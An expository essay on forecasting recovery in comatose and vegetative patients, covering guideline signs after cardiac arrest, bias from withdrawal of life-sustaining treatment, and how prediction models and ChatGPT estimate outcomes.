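Suppose a woman has been in a vegetative state for three months and has a deep pressure sore. The sore would hurt her if she were conscious, so her doctors treat the probability that she is in pain as equal to the probability that she is conscious. They arrange a test that is positive for 80% of conscious patients and negative for 90% of unconscious ones. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

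The doctors judge that leaving her in pain would be 20 times as bad as giving her an opioid she doesn't need. If the probability that she is in pain is p, withholding the opioid has an expected harm of 20p, and giving it has an expected harm of 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Above that, giving the opioid is the better choice.

Two advisers accept all of this and differ only in their priors. One starts from 25%, close to the rate of covert responses that Bodien and colleagues found in unresponsive patients, and the other starts from 5%.

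| Prior | After a positive test | After a negative test | Opioid after a negative test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73% | 6.9% | Yes |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | No |

A positive result leads both to treat her. After a negative one, they disagree, and the prior alone decides whether she gets the drug.

Someone who still believed, as the 1994 task force did, that such patients feel nothing might start from an even lower prior, such as 0.1%. A positive test would raise the probability only to 0.8%, still well below the threshold. A language model could have learned such a prior from older textbooks.

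The example also assumes too high a sensitivity, 80%, when the real tests detected only 38% of patients who visibly followed commands. With a sensitivity of 38% and the same specificity, a negative result lowers the first adviser's estimate only from 25% to 19%, and the second's from 5% to 3.5%. It would change the decision about pain relief only for an adviser whose prior lay between about 5% and 7%.

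The factor of 20 matters as much as the prior. If the doctors feared that sedation would hide her recovery, they might lower the factor to 5. That would raise the threshold to 17%, and neither adviser would recommend an opioid after a negative result on the original test. For a drug with hardly any side effects, the doctors might choose a factor of 100, which would lower the threshold to 1%, and both advisers would recommend treating her.

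Her doctors can therefore narrow the disagreement without settling whether she is conscious. They can give paracetamol regularly and add a short-acting opioid before the nurses clean the sore, when pain is most likely. They can do the next Coma Recovery Scale-Revised examination after the opioid has worn off.

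## Estimating the chance of recovery after coma

In DeTure's second example, a family asks an AI about a comatose relative's prognosis. Doctors have the best evidence on prognosis for patients whose coma followed a cardiac arrest.

Doctors usually try to predict a "poor outcome". Researchers define this by grading patients some months later, often on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). They usually count 0 to 3 as good, which means the person can at least walk without help, and 4 to 6 as poor. Someone who is awake and talking but needs help to walk and wash is therefore in the same group as someone who has died.

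### How long to wait after a cardiac arrest

The *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni et al., 2025) advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before they draw conclusions about recovery. Most patients who will recover well wake within three or four days, so many of them wake before doctors make a forecast that could be wrong. The wait also gives sedatives time to wear off. Even propofol, a short-acting drug, usually needs at least 24 hours to clear, and longer if the kidneys or liver are failing.

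The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025) starts the waiting period later. Before estimating the chance of recovery, doctors should wait until 72 hours after the patient's temperature has returned to normal and sedation has stopped. If the patient was cooled to protect the brain, this is typically at least five days after the cardiac arrest.

### Six signs and the rule of two

Nolan and colleagues list six signs of severe brain injury. Doctors can look for most of them earlier, but should interpret them together at 72 hours or later.

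| Unfavourable sign | What it indicates | When it counts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils do not react to light and eyes do not blink when touched | Brainstem damage | From 72 hours | Sedatives; very small pupils |
| EEG is almost flat, or flat between bursts | Severe loss of activity in the cortex | After 24 hours | Sedatives |
| No N20 wave on either side | Signals from the wrist do not reach the cortex | From 24 hours | Electrical noise from muscles |
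| Neuron-specific enolase above 60 micrograms per litre of blood | Damaged nerve cells have leaked this enzyme | At 48 or 72 hours | Burst red blood cells; some tumours |
| Continuous jerking of the whole body for 30 minutes or more | Widespread injury | Within 72 hours | Shivering or tremor |
| Extensive damage on CT or MRI | Swelling and injury from lack of oxygen | MRI on days 2 to 7; CT repeated at 72 to 96 hours if the first was clear | No standard way to measure the damage |

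The N20 wave is a response in the cortex that doctors check for with a test called somatosensory evoked potentials. A technician electrically stimulates a nerve at the wrist and looks for the wave about 20 milliseconds later.

The rule applies to patients who do not obey commands at 72 hours, including some who are not in a coma. A poor outcome is very likely if at least two of the six signs are present and drugs or another illness cannot explain the patient's condition. Resuscitation Council UK uses the same rule. The American Heart Association also warns against relying on any single finding, but it accepts a newer blood marker, neurofilament light chain. The European guideline does not yet accept this marker because laboratories lack consistent thresholds.

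A second sign is necessary because any single sign can be wrong. In one study of 845 patients, hospitals' own readings of the EEG wrongly indicated a poor outcome in 7% of the patients who recovered well (the false positive rate). If two signs each had a false positive rate of 5% and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.25% of patients who recover well. But the errors can be related, because a sedative can flatten the EEG and suppress the reflexes in the same patient.

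Three studies of 1,791 patients combined tested the 2021 version of the rule and found no false positives, but given the statistical uncertainty, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers, 51% wanted a rate of no more than 0.1% before withdrawing treatment from someone who might otherwise recover. To show that the rule meets that limit, researchers would have to follow about 3,000 patients who recovered well and find no false positives among them.

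### When the signs do not agree

The 2021 rule produced no prognosis for almost half of patients, and 21% of them recovered. Most of the signs also miss many patients who will do badly. Absent reflexes identify about 20% of these patients, and a missing N20 wave identifies 30 to 65%, according to *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a 2026 review.

The 2025 guideline therefore adds four signs of possible recovery: pulling away from pain or reaching towards it, a normal enolase level, a continuous EEG without abnormal discharges, and an MRI without signs of damage from lack of oxygen. In a recent study of patients without two agreeing unfavourable signs, more than 60% of those with at least one favourable sign had a good outcome at six months. Among those with two favourable signs and no unfavourable ones, more than 80% did.

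Some patients have one favourable and one unfavourable sign. In one study, 11% of them recovered, compared with 3% of patients who had only an unfavourable sign. In another, 33 of 104 patients with mixed signs (32%) recovered well. A doctor who confidently predicts that such a patient will or won't recover is going beyond the evidence.

Nolan and colleagues advise doctors to keep observing and re-examining patients whose signs are inconclusive. Three studies identified 154 patients who woke at least 48 hours after sedation had stopped, the last on day 23. Between 73 and 90% of these patients had a good neurological outcome. However, the chance of waking falls the longer a patient stays unconscious.

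### Why traumatic injury is harder to forecast

A cardiac arrest cuts off blood to the whole brain at once, so tests of a few pathways can show how severe the overall damage is. A blow to the head may bruise one area, tear nerve fibres in another and cause bleeding that presses on the brainstem, so two patients with the same score on the Glasgow Coma Scale can have quite different injuries. Some of this damage is reversible. A pupil may stop reacting to light because of pressure inside the skull, then react again after surgeons remove a blood clot.

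*Favourable outcome in a subset of ultra-severe traumatic brain injury patients*, a 2026 study from one hospital, examined patients with the lowest coma scores, 3 to 5. A minority made a near-complete or complete recovery. They tended to be young, to have no other serious illness, and not to have fixed pupils on both sides. Pupils that improved after treatment were also a good sign, so an assessment made on arrival can soon be out of date.

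Recovery also takes longer. In 2021 McCrea and colleagues reported results from TRACK-TBI, a large American project that follows people with traumatic brain injury. Of 79 patients in a vegetative state two weeks after injury, 62 (78%) regained consciousness within a year. Many remained disabled, and only a quarter of those with available data became fully oriented, meaning they knew who they were, where they were and the date.

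Doctors can use statistical models, such as CRASH and IMPACT, that combine age, pupil reactions, movement and other findings. These models estimate outcomes for a group of similar patients, so an estimate of 30% still leaves a family very uncertain about one person. Lissak and Young note that American guidelines from 2018 advise doctors not to tell families in the first 28 days of a disorder of consciousness, whatever its cause, that the outlook is universally poor.

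### How a forecast causes the outcome it predicts

Most deaths from brain injury after a cardiac arrest follow a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, usually because doctors expect a poor outcome. The same is true of many deaths after trauma. In two Dutch trauma centres, 71% of in-hospital deaths followed withdrawal, according to *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*. A forecast of a poor outcome can therefore be self-fulfilling, and nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

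Suppose 100 patients show a sign taken to predict no recovery, but 10 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors trust the sign and withdraw treatment from 90 of the patients, without knowing which ones would recover. On average, nine of the ten recoverable patients die, leaving one recorded recovery in 100. The sign then appears to be right 99% of the time, although its true accuracy is 90%. If doctors withdrew treatment from all 100, the sign would appear to be right every time.

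Withdrawing treatment is the most obvious way a pessimistic forecast can become self-fulfilling, but withholding treatment can have the same effect. *Burying our mistakes*, a 2020 ethics paper, points out that patients with a poor forecast may not receive ventilation, pressure monitoring or brain surgery that others would get. Their worse results then seem to confirm the forecast, even though no treatment was withdrawn.

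Researchers could avoid the problem by hiding test results from the treating team, but this is rarely possible. Doctors must examine their patients, and hiding an EEG could leave a treatable seizure untreated. A 2013 review that Nolan and colleagues cite found that 64 of 73 studies of prognosis after cardiac arrest (88%) were at risk of this bias. AI systems that predict recovery use data from the same records.

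### Patients whose treatment continued

Researchers can check the forecasts by studying patients whose treatment did not stop early. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest, and none had treatment withdrawn during the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome, 25 were alive with a poor outcome and 43 had died.

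The researchers counted four unfavourable signs: absent reflexes, the worst EEG patterns, a missing N20 wave and a very high enolase level. They set the enolase threshold at 90 micrograms per litre, which is higher than the threshold in the European guideline. The table shows how often signs recorded in the first week and in the first two weeks wrongly predicted a poor outcome.

| Finding | First week | First two weeks |
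|---|---|---|
| Absent reflexes among patients who recovered well | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
| Worst EEG patterns among patients who recovered well | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| Good recoveries among patients with at least two unfavourable signs | 1 of 15 | 0 of 16 |

Only one patient recovered well despite two signs of a poor outcome, which were absent reflexes and a bad EEG. These are the two signs that sedatives can imitate, although doctors had stopped sedation before the patient joined the study. Both signs were gone by the second week, so repeating the tests then would have corrected the forecast if nobody had already acted on it.

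These results support the rule of two, but 16 patients are too few to show that it is never wrong. With no good recoveries among 16 patients, the true rate of good recovery could plausibly be as high as about 20%. Larger studies from South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment, also found no false positives with pairs of signs, so a rate that high is unlikely.

Of the 53 patients with no unfavourable signs in the first week, 29 still had a poor outcome. The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised helped predict the outcome for patients with one unfavourable sign or none. Their first scores were about the same whether they later did well or badly, but their best scores within two weeks differed greatly, with a median of 17 out of 23 for those who did well and 4 for those who did badly. The scores became informative only in the second week, after many hospitals would already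 have made a decision.

Goetze and colleagues also looked at the 39 patients they had excluded because treatment stopped early. The N20 wave was missing in 48% of those tested, compared with 7% of the patients who had a poor outcome despite continued treatment. A statistical model gave 27 of the 30 patients with complete data at least a 90% probability of a poor outcome. This suggests these hospitals seldom withdrew treatment from patients with good prospects. But the exclusions left only three patients with a missing N20 wave in the main analysis, so the study could barely test this sign, which many withdrawal decisions rely on. Doctors and families also knew the test results throughout, and the researchers did not record whether anyone limited treatment after the fourth week.

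In 2024, Sanders and colleagues used TRACK-TBI data to estimate what might have happened to patients with traumatic brain injury who died after treatment was withdrawn, if treatment had continued. Half had treatment withdrawn within about five days. The researchers used each patient's age, injuries and other characteristics to calculate the probability that doctors would stop treatment. They then matched 80 of the 90 patients to others with a similar probability whose treatment had continued.

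Of the 56 matched patients with six months of follow-up, 31 (55%) died anyway. More than 30% of the survivors, or about one in seven of all 56 patients, regained at least partial independence, meaning they could be left alone at home for eight hours a day. Among the patients most likely to have treatment withdrawn, none reached this level by six months, but some did by twelve.

Matching can only account for what the project recorded. If doctors withdrew treatment partly because of something missing from the data, such as a detail on a scan, the patients who died may have had worse prospects than their matches. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that all patients whose treatment is withdrawn in the first week would have died anyway.

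A third approach is to ask experts. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), 38 international specialists reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients who had died after treatment was limited or withdrawn. They believed that 913 of the patients (64%) had had some chance of recovery. That chance may have been small, so the figure does not show how many would have recovered. The reviewers' opinions, like the original forecasts, cannot be checked.

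### How much withdrawal varies

Rates of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment differ widely between hospitals, which suggests that the decision depends on more than how badly patients are injured. In 2011 Turgeon and colleagues studied 720 patients with severe traumatic brain injury at six Canadian trauma centres. The share of deaths that followed withdrawal ranged from 45% to 87% across the centres. Nolan and colleagues cite a study of nine American hospitals in which the rate of withdrawal for neurological reasons within 72 hours of a cardiac arrest ranged from 20% to 60%. Guidelines advise waiting longer than that. Early withdrawal was less common where neurologists saw more of the patients.

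Doctors in southern Europe are less inclined to withdraw treatment, and this is reflected in the condition of survivors. Six months after a cardiac arrest, 1 of 243 survivors in a northern European study was in a vegetative state, compared with 61 of 195 (31%) in an Italian one. Individual doctors also disagree about the ethics. In a survey that Lissak and Young cite, only 34% of doctors and nurses saw stopping a treatment as morally equivalent to never starting it.

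In *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 studies of severe brain injury. Older patients were consistently more likely to have treatment withdrawn, and the risk typically rose by 2 to 6% with each extra year of age. Age is partly a legitimate reason to withdraw treatment, because older people recover less well. But in one study, age predicted early withdrawal better than injury severity did.

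Most of the American studies that examined race found that doctors and families withdrew treatment from White patients more often than from others. In one study, the odds were 30% lower for Black patients and 60% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. People in wealthier neighbourhoods were more likely to have treatment withdrawn, but people with private insurance were less likely to have it withdrawn than those with public insurance. Some of these differences may reflect what patients and families want, and some may reflect how doctors treat them, but it is seldom possible to tell which from hospital records.

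A forecast based on past patients reflects all these influences. Two hospitals could give the same person different odds of survival because one waits longer.

### What covert consciousness adds to a forecast

None of the six signs in the European rule shows whether a patient's brain responds to commands when their body does not. The 2019 EEG study by Claassen and colleagues suggests that this ability, called covert consciousness, matters for recovery. A year after the injury, 7 of the 16 patients with covert consciousness (44%) could function independently for at least eight hours a day, compared with 12 of the 84 without it (14%).

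Across both groups, 19% reached that level, so a positive test raised the chance to 44%, while a negative one lowered it only to 14%. The true effect of covert consciousness may be stronger, because about five of the 16 positive results were probably false. But with so few patients, a few different outcomes would change the percentages considerably.

A positive result is a good reason to delay withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, but more than half of the patients who had one did not regain this much independence. A negative result adds little information, and doctors who treated it as another unfavourable sign could create a new self-fulfilling prophecy.

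### Which outcomes a patient would accept

The state a patient will reach is a factual question, even when nobody can answer it with certainty, but whether that state would be acceptable depends on the patient's values. The phrase "poor outcome" mixes the two, because researchers chose which kinds of survival to group with death when they divided the scale. Some studies divide it differently and count everyone who regains consciousness as a success. The American Heart Association acknowledges that neither version accounts for what individual patients want.

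In an invented example, two men have the same injury and the same forecast: a 10% chance of living independently, a 30% chance of being awake and recognising their families but needing daily care, and a 60% chance of dying or remaining in a vegetative state. The first man has often told his wife that he would rather die than depend on others. The second looked after a disabled brother for years and has said that he would want to live as long as he could recognise his children. The first has a 10% chance of an outcome he would accept, and the second has a 40% chance. A doctor or an AI that used the standard scale would tell both families that there was a 90% chance of a poor outcome.

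Nolan and colleagues therefore advise doctors to discuss prognosis separately from withdrawing treatment. Stopping treatment can be right even when the brain may well recover, for instance if other organs are failing. Three of the patients whom Goetze and colleagues excluded had a calculated probability of a poor outcome below 90%, and for one of them it was only 20%. All three had serious illnesses outside the brain, which may explain why treatment stopped.

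Doctors can rarely look up a patient's wishes, because nearly 70% of people in the United States have no written instructions, according to Lissak and Young. Relatives therefore have to work out what the patient would have chosen. The law determines who may make the final decision.

### The case against waiting indefinitely

Delaying withdrawal, which is irreversible, allows time for a better forecast, but it can also do serious harm. In the German study, 16 of the 101 patients were alive after a year with the most severe grade of disability, bedridden and needing constant care. Some people would accept that life, while others would have refused the treatment that led to it.

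Waiting can also mean that stopping tube feeding becomes the only way to let a patient die. The brainstem withstands a lack of oxygen better than the cortex, so a patient may start to breathe unaided without regaining awareness. If a patient still needs a ventilator two to three weeks after the injury, doctors often have to replace the breathing tube with a surgical opening in the neck and place a feeding tube in the stomach.

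Lissak and Young describe interviews with 51 relatives of people with long-term disorders of consciousness. Some continued treatment they were sure the patient would not have wanted, because they could not bear the thought of the patient dying of starvation or dehydration. Many believed that the patient was uncomfortable and had considered hastening death by a method they thought kinder. Relatives may also spend years as carers. These burdens do not by themselves justify withdrawing treatment, but a doctor who says "let's wait and see" should tell the family about them.

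A time-limited trial of treatment is a compromise. Suppose a woman is still unconscious five days after a cardiac arrest and has one unfavourable sign. Her doctors and family agree to continue full treatment until day 14 and discuss which outcomes she would have accepted. The doctors stop sedation as soon as it is safe, repeat the EEG and examine her several times with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. If she begins to follow a mirror with her eyes, they extend the trial. If a second unfavourable sign appears and she still shows no response, the family can decide whether to continue treatment before she needs surgery for a longer-term airway.

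## Asking an AI for a prognosis

A family can ask a language model whether a comatose relative will recover. A hospital can also use a prediction model, a program that researchers fit to the records of past patients with known outcomes. Both may estimate a 10% chance of recovery, but they produce that number in different ways. Either can be too pessimistic even if its training included nothing about consciousness.

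### Prediction models and language models

To build a prediction model, researchers collect the records of hundreds or thousands of patients, including their age, pupil reactions, test results and eventual outcome. A program adjusts the weight given to each finding until the estimates fit the outcomes as closely as possible. The researchers then test the model on patients whose records they left out of the training. The finished model predicts one outcome for one kind of patient, and only if someone enters the required findings.

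A general-purpose language model can answer questions about any patient described in everyday words, and it can explain its answers. The percentages it gives come from patterns in its training text and from the wording of the question. Developers do not normally adjust them to match real patients' outcomes.

Researchers judge forecasts on two separate qualities. The first is discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gave a better forecast to a randomly chosen patient who recovered than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

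Calibration is how closely a model's percentages match actual recovery rates. Among patients given a 30% chance of recovery, about 30% should recover. A model that gave a 20% chance to everyone who recovered and a 10% chance to everyone else would have a perfect AUC, but the family of every patient who recovered would have heard a gloomy forecast.

### How withdrawal distorts the records

Suppose 40 comatose patients share a bad sign, and eight of them (20%) would recover with continued treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 30 of the 40 without knowing which ones would recover. On average, six of the eight are among those 30, and they die. The records show two recoveries among 40 patients, so a model trained on them estimates the chance of recovery at 5%.

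Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital would not expose the error. If doctors there keep withdrawing treatment at the same rate, about 5% of new patients with the sign will recover, and the model will seem perfectly calibrated. Its 5% estimate is correct under that hospital's practices, but the family wants to know the chance of recovery if treatment continued, which is 20%.

Withdrawal of treatment is common in real records too. Of the 2,391 comatose survivors of cardiac arrest in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 60% died after doctors limited or withdrew treatment, so nobody could observe whether they would have recovered.

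A language model can pick up the same bias from its training text. If a biased study reports that 5% of patients with a certain sign recover, a model that quotes the study accurately still gives the family a distorted figure. The training text could also make forecasts more optimistic, because newspapers are more likely to report a surprising awakening than an expected death. Both effects are inferred from how language models work, and their size is unknown.

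A gloomy forecast from an AI is poor evidence for DeTure's conjecture. A model could give one simply because it was trained on data from patients whose treatment was stopped.

### How an accurate model can cause harm

Unbiased records do not remove the danger, because doctors may change a patient's treatment when they see the forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented cancer clinic. In the example, patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The clinic wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients, so it builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. Those are the patients radiotherapy would have helped. Without it they die even sooner,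 and the model separates the two groups better than before.

The same thing could happen with coma. In another invented example, a hospital has always continued treatment for everyone. Among its comatose patients, 20% of those with a certain bad sign recover, compared with 60% of those without it. A model trained on these patients learns both figures correctly. The hospital then starts withdrawing treatment from patients whose predicted chance of recovery is below 25%, and every patient with the sign dies.

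| | Patients without the sign | Patients with the sign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast of recovery | 60% | 20% | |
| Recoveries before the new rule | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 0.71 |
| Recoveries after the new rule | 24 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.86 |

Eight people who would have recovered are dead, but the model's AUC has risen, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

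Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this pattern holds when the model uses a single yes-or-no finding, everyone previously received the treatment, the treatment helps patients with and without the finding, and doctors now give it only to patients with a good forecast. Patients with a good forecast then do as well as before, while those with a bad forecast do worse. The difference between the groups grows, so the AUC cannot fall. In simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually powerful treatments.

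Similarly, a model's AUC can fall because the model is helping to save lives. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with a severe infection. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the blood pressure holds, the warning looks like a false alarm, so the model may appear less accurate.

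Calibration reveals more. In the coma example, the model forecasts a 20% chance of recovery for patients with the sign and none recover, so comparing its forecasts with outcomes would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, under similar conditions, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has been useless for their decisions, because they either treat everyone as they did before or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference.

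The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent patients, which can make matters worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give an invented example about patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors offer patients a machine that adds oxygen to the blood only if their chance of survival is at least 10%. The model's forecast for the transplant patients is 9%, so they do not get the machine, and they die. When engineers retrain the model five years later, its forecast for the group drops to 0%. The machines may have improved since then, but the model's data cannot show whether these patients would now benefit.

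Neither paper shows how often this happens in practice. The proofs also assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, but intensive care units already withdraw treatment from some patients and continue it for others.

### Ways to correct the bias

One solution is to train models on patients whose treatment continued. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* (2023) points to studies from places where culture, law or religion rules out limiting treatment. These studies avoid most of the bias, but a model trained on their data may not suit a country with different patients and different intensive care.

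Researchers can also leave out patients whose treatment stopped early, as Goetze and colleagues did in their German study of cardiac arrest. They concede that this may have removed the most severely injured patients, but argue that outcomes in the remaining group still ranged from full recovery to death.

A model could also give less statistical weight to outcomes that an earlier decision influenced. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, and accept that it leaves the model with less to learn from. Of the 40 patients with the bad sign, 30 had their treatment stopped. If the model ignores those 30, it is left with two recoveries among ten patients, which gives the correct figure of 20%. But with only ten patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Giving the 30 patients half weight keeps more of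 the data but raises the estimate only from 5% to 8%.

Even ignoring the patients whose treatment was stopped works only if doctors chose whom to keep treating without regard to their prospects. Suppose doctors kept treating the ten patients who looked most promising, and that group included five of the eight who could recover. The model would then learn a recovery rate of 50% and give other families false hope.

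Causal methods are meant to correct for how doctors choose which patients to keep treating. In one, inverse probability weighting, each patient whose treatment continued also represents similar patients whose treatment stopped. If doctors continued treatment for one in four patients of a certain age with a certain injury, each patient who stayed on treatment counts four times. The method fails if doctors acted on something missing from the records, such as how frail a patient looked. It also fails if doctors withdrew treatment from every patient of a certain kind, because no similar patient whose treatment continued can represent them.

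Practical circumstances can also affect the choice. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* tried to account for withdrawal but found the bias difficult to eliminate. In the study, the patients with a poor prognosis who died after withdrawal were more often on a ventilator without a surgical airway or a feeding tube in the stomach. This made it easier to let them die but had no direct bearing on whether their brains could recover.

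Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether a model helps patients. Researchers would randomly choose which hospitals or teams get the model, then compare outcomes for all patients in the groups with and without it. Such trials are expensive and can take years, during which treatments may change and the model may become out of date. For coma, researchers would also have to decide whether survival with severe disability counts as a better outcome than death, and patients disagree about that.

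### A model for prolonged disorders of consciousness

Some models forecast recovery for patients who are long past their first days in intensive care. *Construction and validation of a prognostic model for clinical outcomes* (Feng and Zhang, 2026) used records from a rehabilitation department in Nanchang, China, for patients who had been in a vegetative or minimally conscious state for at least 28 days. Of 304 patients, 65 lacked important data, which left 239. A year after admission, 97 of them were conscious, many presumably with severe disabilities, and 142 were dead or in a vegetative state.

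Feng and Zhang compared five types of model on 72 patients whose data had not been used in training. The best model combined many small decision trees and reached an AUC of 0.922 (plausible range 0.847 to 0.979). Logistic regression, an older and simpler method, reached 0.895, which is within that range, so the more complex model may have had no real advantage.

Nearly all the model's mistakes were too pessimistic, although its AUC looks excellent. Its published error rates imply that it correctly classified 42 of the 43 patients with a poor outcome but only 18 of the 29 who were conscious a year later. It forecast death or a vegetative state for the other 11, so 11 of its 53 forecasts of a poor outcome (21%) were wrong. Feng and Zhang acknowledge that the model may underestimate recovery in some patients and advise doctors to choose the cut-off with care. With a lower cut-off, the model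 would miss fewer recoveries, but more families would be told to expect a recovery that did not happen.

Early withdrawal of treatment cannot directly explain these mistakes, because everyone in the study had already survived four weeks. The model was simply conservative in predicting good outcomes.

Doctors may also be unable to match the reported accuracy at the bedside. One of the most influential inputs was the total length of the hospital stay, which a doctor making a forecast at admission would have to guess. Feng and Zhang warn that the length of stay also partly reflects medical setbacks, family support and the hospital's own discharge practices.

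### Models that predict what doctors will do

Withdrawing life-sustaining treatment strongly affects outcomes, so researchers have also tried to predict withdrawal. In *Machine Learning Models to Predict Withdrawal of Life-sustaining Therapy*, Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues analysed American trauma records from 2017 to 2021. Of 155,639 patients with severe traumatic brain injury, 32,385 (21%) had treatment withdrawn, half of them within about 46 hours.

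A model that used only information available at admission predicted withdrawal of treatment with an AUC of 0.875. Adding information from the whole hospital stay raised the AUC only to 0.896, which means much of what predicted the decision was known on the first day. The three most important factors were the patient's age, the best coma score in the emergency department, and how often the hospital withdrew treatment overall.

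Cobler-Lichter and colleagues conclude that a hospital's culture influences the decision regardless of the patient's condition. Their conference abstract does not establish this firmly, because hospitals with high rates may receive patients whose injuries are worse than the records show, or serve families with different wishes. But if the conclusion is right, a model that predicts death from the same records will partly predict hospital habits. Removing the hospital's name from the data would not solve the problem, because the data would still include the deaths those habits contributed to.

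In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, a Dutch team (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) deliberately modelled doctors' choices. They showed 25 invented cases to 36 intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals, who chose in each case between continuing treatment, continuing it for a one-week trial, and withdrawing it. The team then calculated how strongly each of 12 factors influenced the choices. A doctor who enters a new patient's details into the model sees what percentage of colleagues would probably choose each option. In one example, only 9% would continue treatment without a time limit.

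Doctors enter their own expectations of how disabled the patient will be into the system, which does not predict recovery. Any pessimism in those expectations therefore carries over into the result.

Age had the largest influence. According to the published weights, each extra 15 years cut the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing treatment about sixfold, while going from little or no neurological disability to severe disability cut them about fourfold. If the patient or family would probably find future physical disability unacceptable, the odds fell by a factor of about 27. These figures are approximate because the model gives each step in age or disability the same effect, and Thoral and colleagues found that some steps had different effects.

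Showing these influences could be useful, because a doctor who sees that a patient's age accounts for most of the result can ask whether age deserves so much weight. But the percentages show what colleagues would do, which may not be right. Thoral and colleagues warn that the system may reinforce majority opinion, and note that in similar experiments members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did. The cases also didn't specify a disease. Four of the paper's authors own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology.

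Staff who might use such tools have mixed feelings about them. *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, by Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues, surveyed 38 neurocritical care staff and found that 65% thought AI could help in discussions about withdrawal and the goals of care. The benefit they mentioned most often was less variation between decisions (58%), ahead of a more accurate prognosis (45%). Their main worries were over-reliance on AI (87%) and errors in existing data and publications (76%). In written comments, they worried most about how AI forecasts would affect conversations with families.

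Less variation between hospitals' prognoses is an improvement only if the shared prognosis is right. Some hospitals now continue treatment for patients from whom others would withdraw it, and researchers can learn from the difference. If every hospital followed the same pessimistic model, families would hear the same forecast everywhere, and fewer patients would be treated long enough to recover and show that the forecast was wrong.

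### How language models forecast outcomes after brain haemorrhage

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared a language model with a prediction model. They used the records of 435 intensive care patients in Taiwan who had bleeding into the brain not caused by an injury, 86 (20%) of whom died in hospital. The prediction model was trained on data from 1,016 other patients at the same hospitals. The language model was GPT-5.3 Instant, accessed through the ordinary ChatGPT website in March 2026. Both models received the same 18 facts about each patient at admission, such as pupil reactions and coma scores.

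The researchers asked ChatGPT for a probability of death in four ways: outright, after showing it examples of other patients, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with both the examples and the instruction. All the example patients had died. The table shows how many patients ChatGPT gave at least a 50% risk of death with each method.

| Method | AUC | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
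|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction model | 0.913 | 58% | 5% |
| ChatGPT, question only | 0.874 | 97% | 44% |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 0.861 | 99% | 62% |
| ChatGPT, with reasoning | 0.868 | 90% | 35% |
| ChatGPT, with examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 90% | 33% |

ChatGPT ranked the patients by risk fairly well, and the prompt's wording hardly affected its AUC, a measure of ranking. The wording had a much larger effect on the chances of death it gave. When the prompt included examples of patients who died, ChatGPT gave 62% of the survivors at least an even chance of dying, compared with 33% when the prompt also told it to reason. The wording could therefore have mattered more to a family asking for a patient's chance of dying than to a doctor asking which patients were in most danger.

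Kuo and colleagues did not test calibration, and they caution against taking their results as proof that the percentages were wrong. However, arithmetic shows that the percentages were too high on average. With the examples, ChatGPT gave 301 of the 435 patients a risk of at least 50%. Even if it had given everyone else a risk of zero, the average would have been 35%, but only 20% of the patients died. The same calculation gives a minimum average of 22% to 27% for the other three wordings.

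The prediction model made the opposite kind of mistake at this cut-off, giving 42% of the patients who died a risk of death below 50%. With a cut-off of about 16%, it identified 83% of the deaths and 83% of the survivors. The withdrawal problem may also affect this model, because the researchers counted every death in hospital. If any of these patients died because treatment stopped, the model learned to predict those deaths too.

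ChatGPT ranked the movement part of the coma scale among the more important factors, while the prediction model gave it very little weight. Textbooks treat movement as an important sign, but in these records other findings may already have supplied the same information. So ChatGPT's explanation could sound medically sensible without matching what best predicted death in these patients.

The researchers gave ChatGPT data on all 435 patients in one table and ran each wording of the prompt once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A doctor would more likely describe a single patient.

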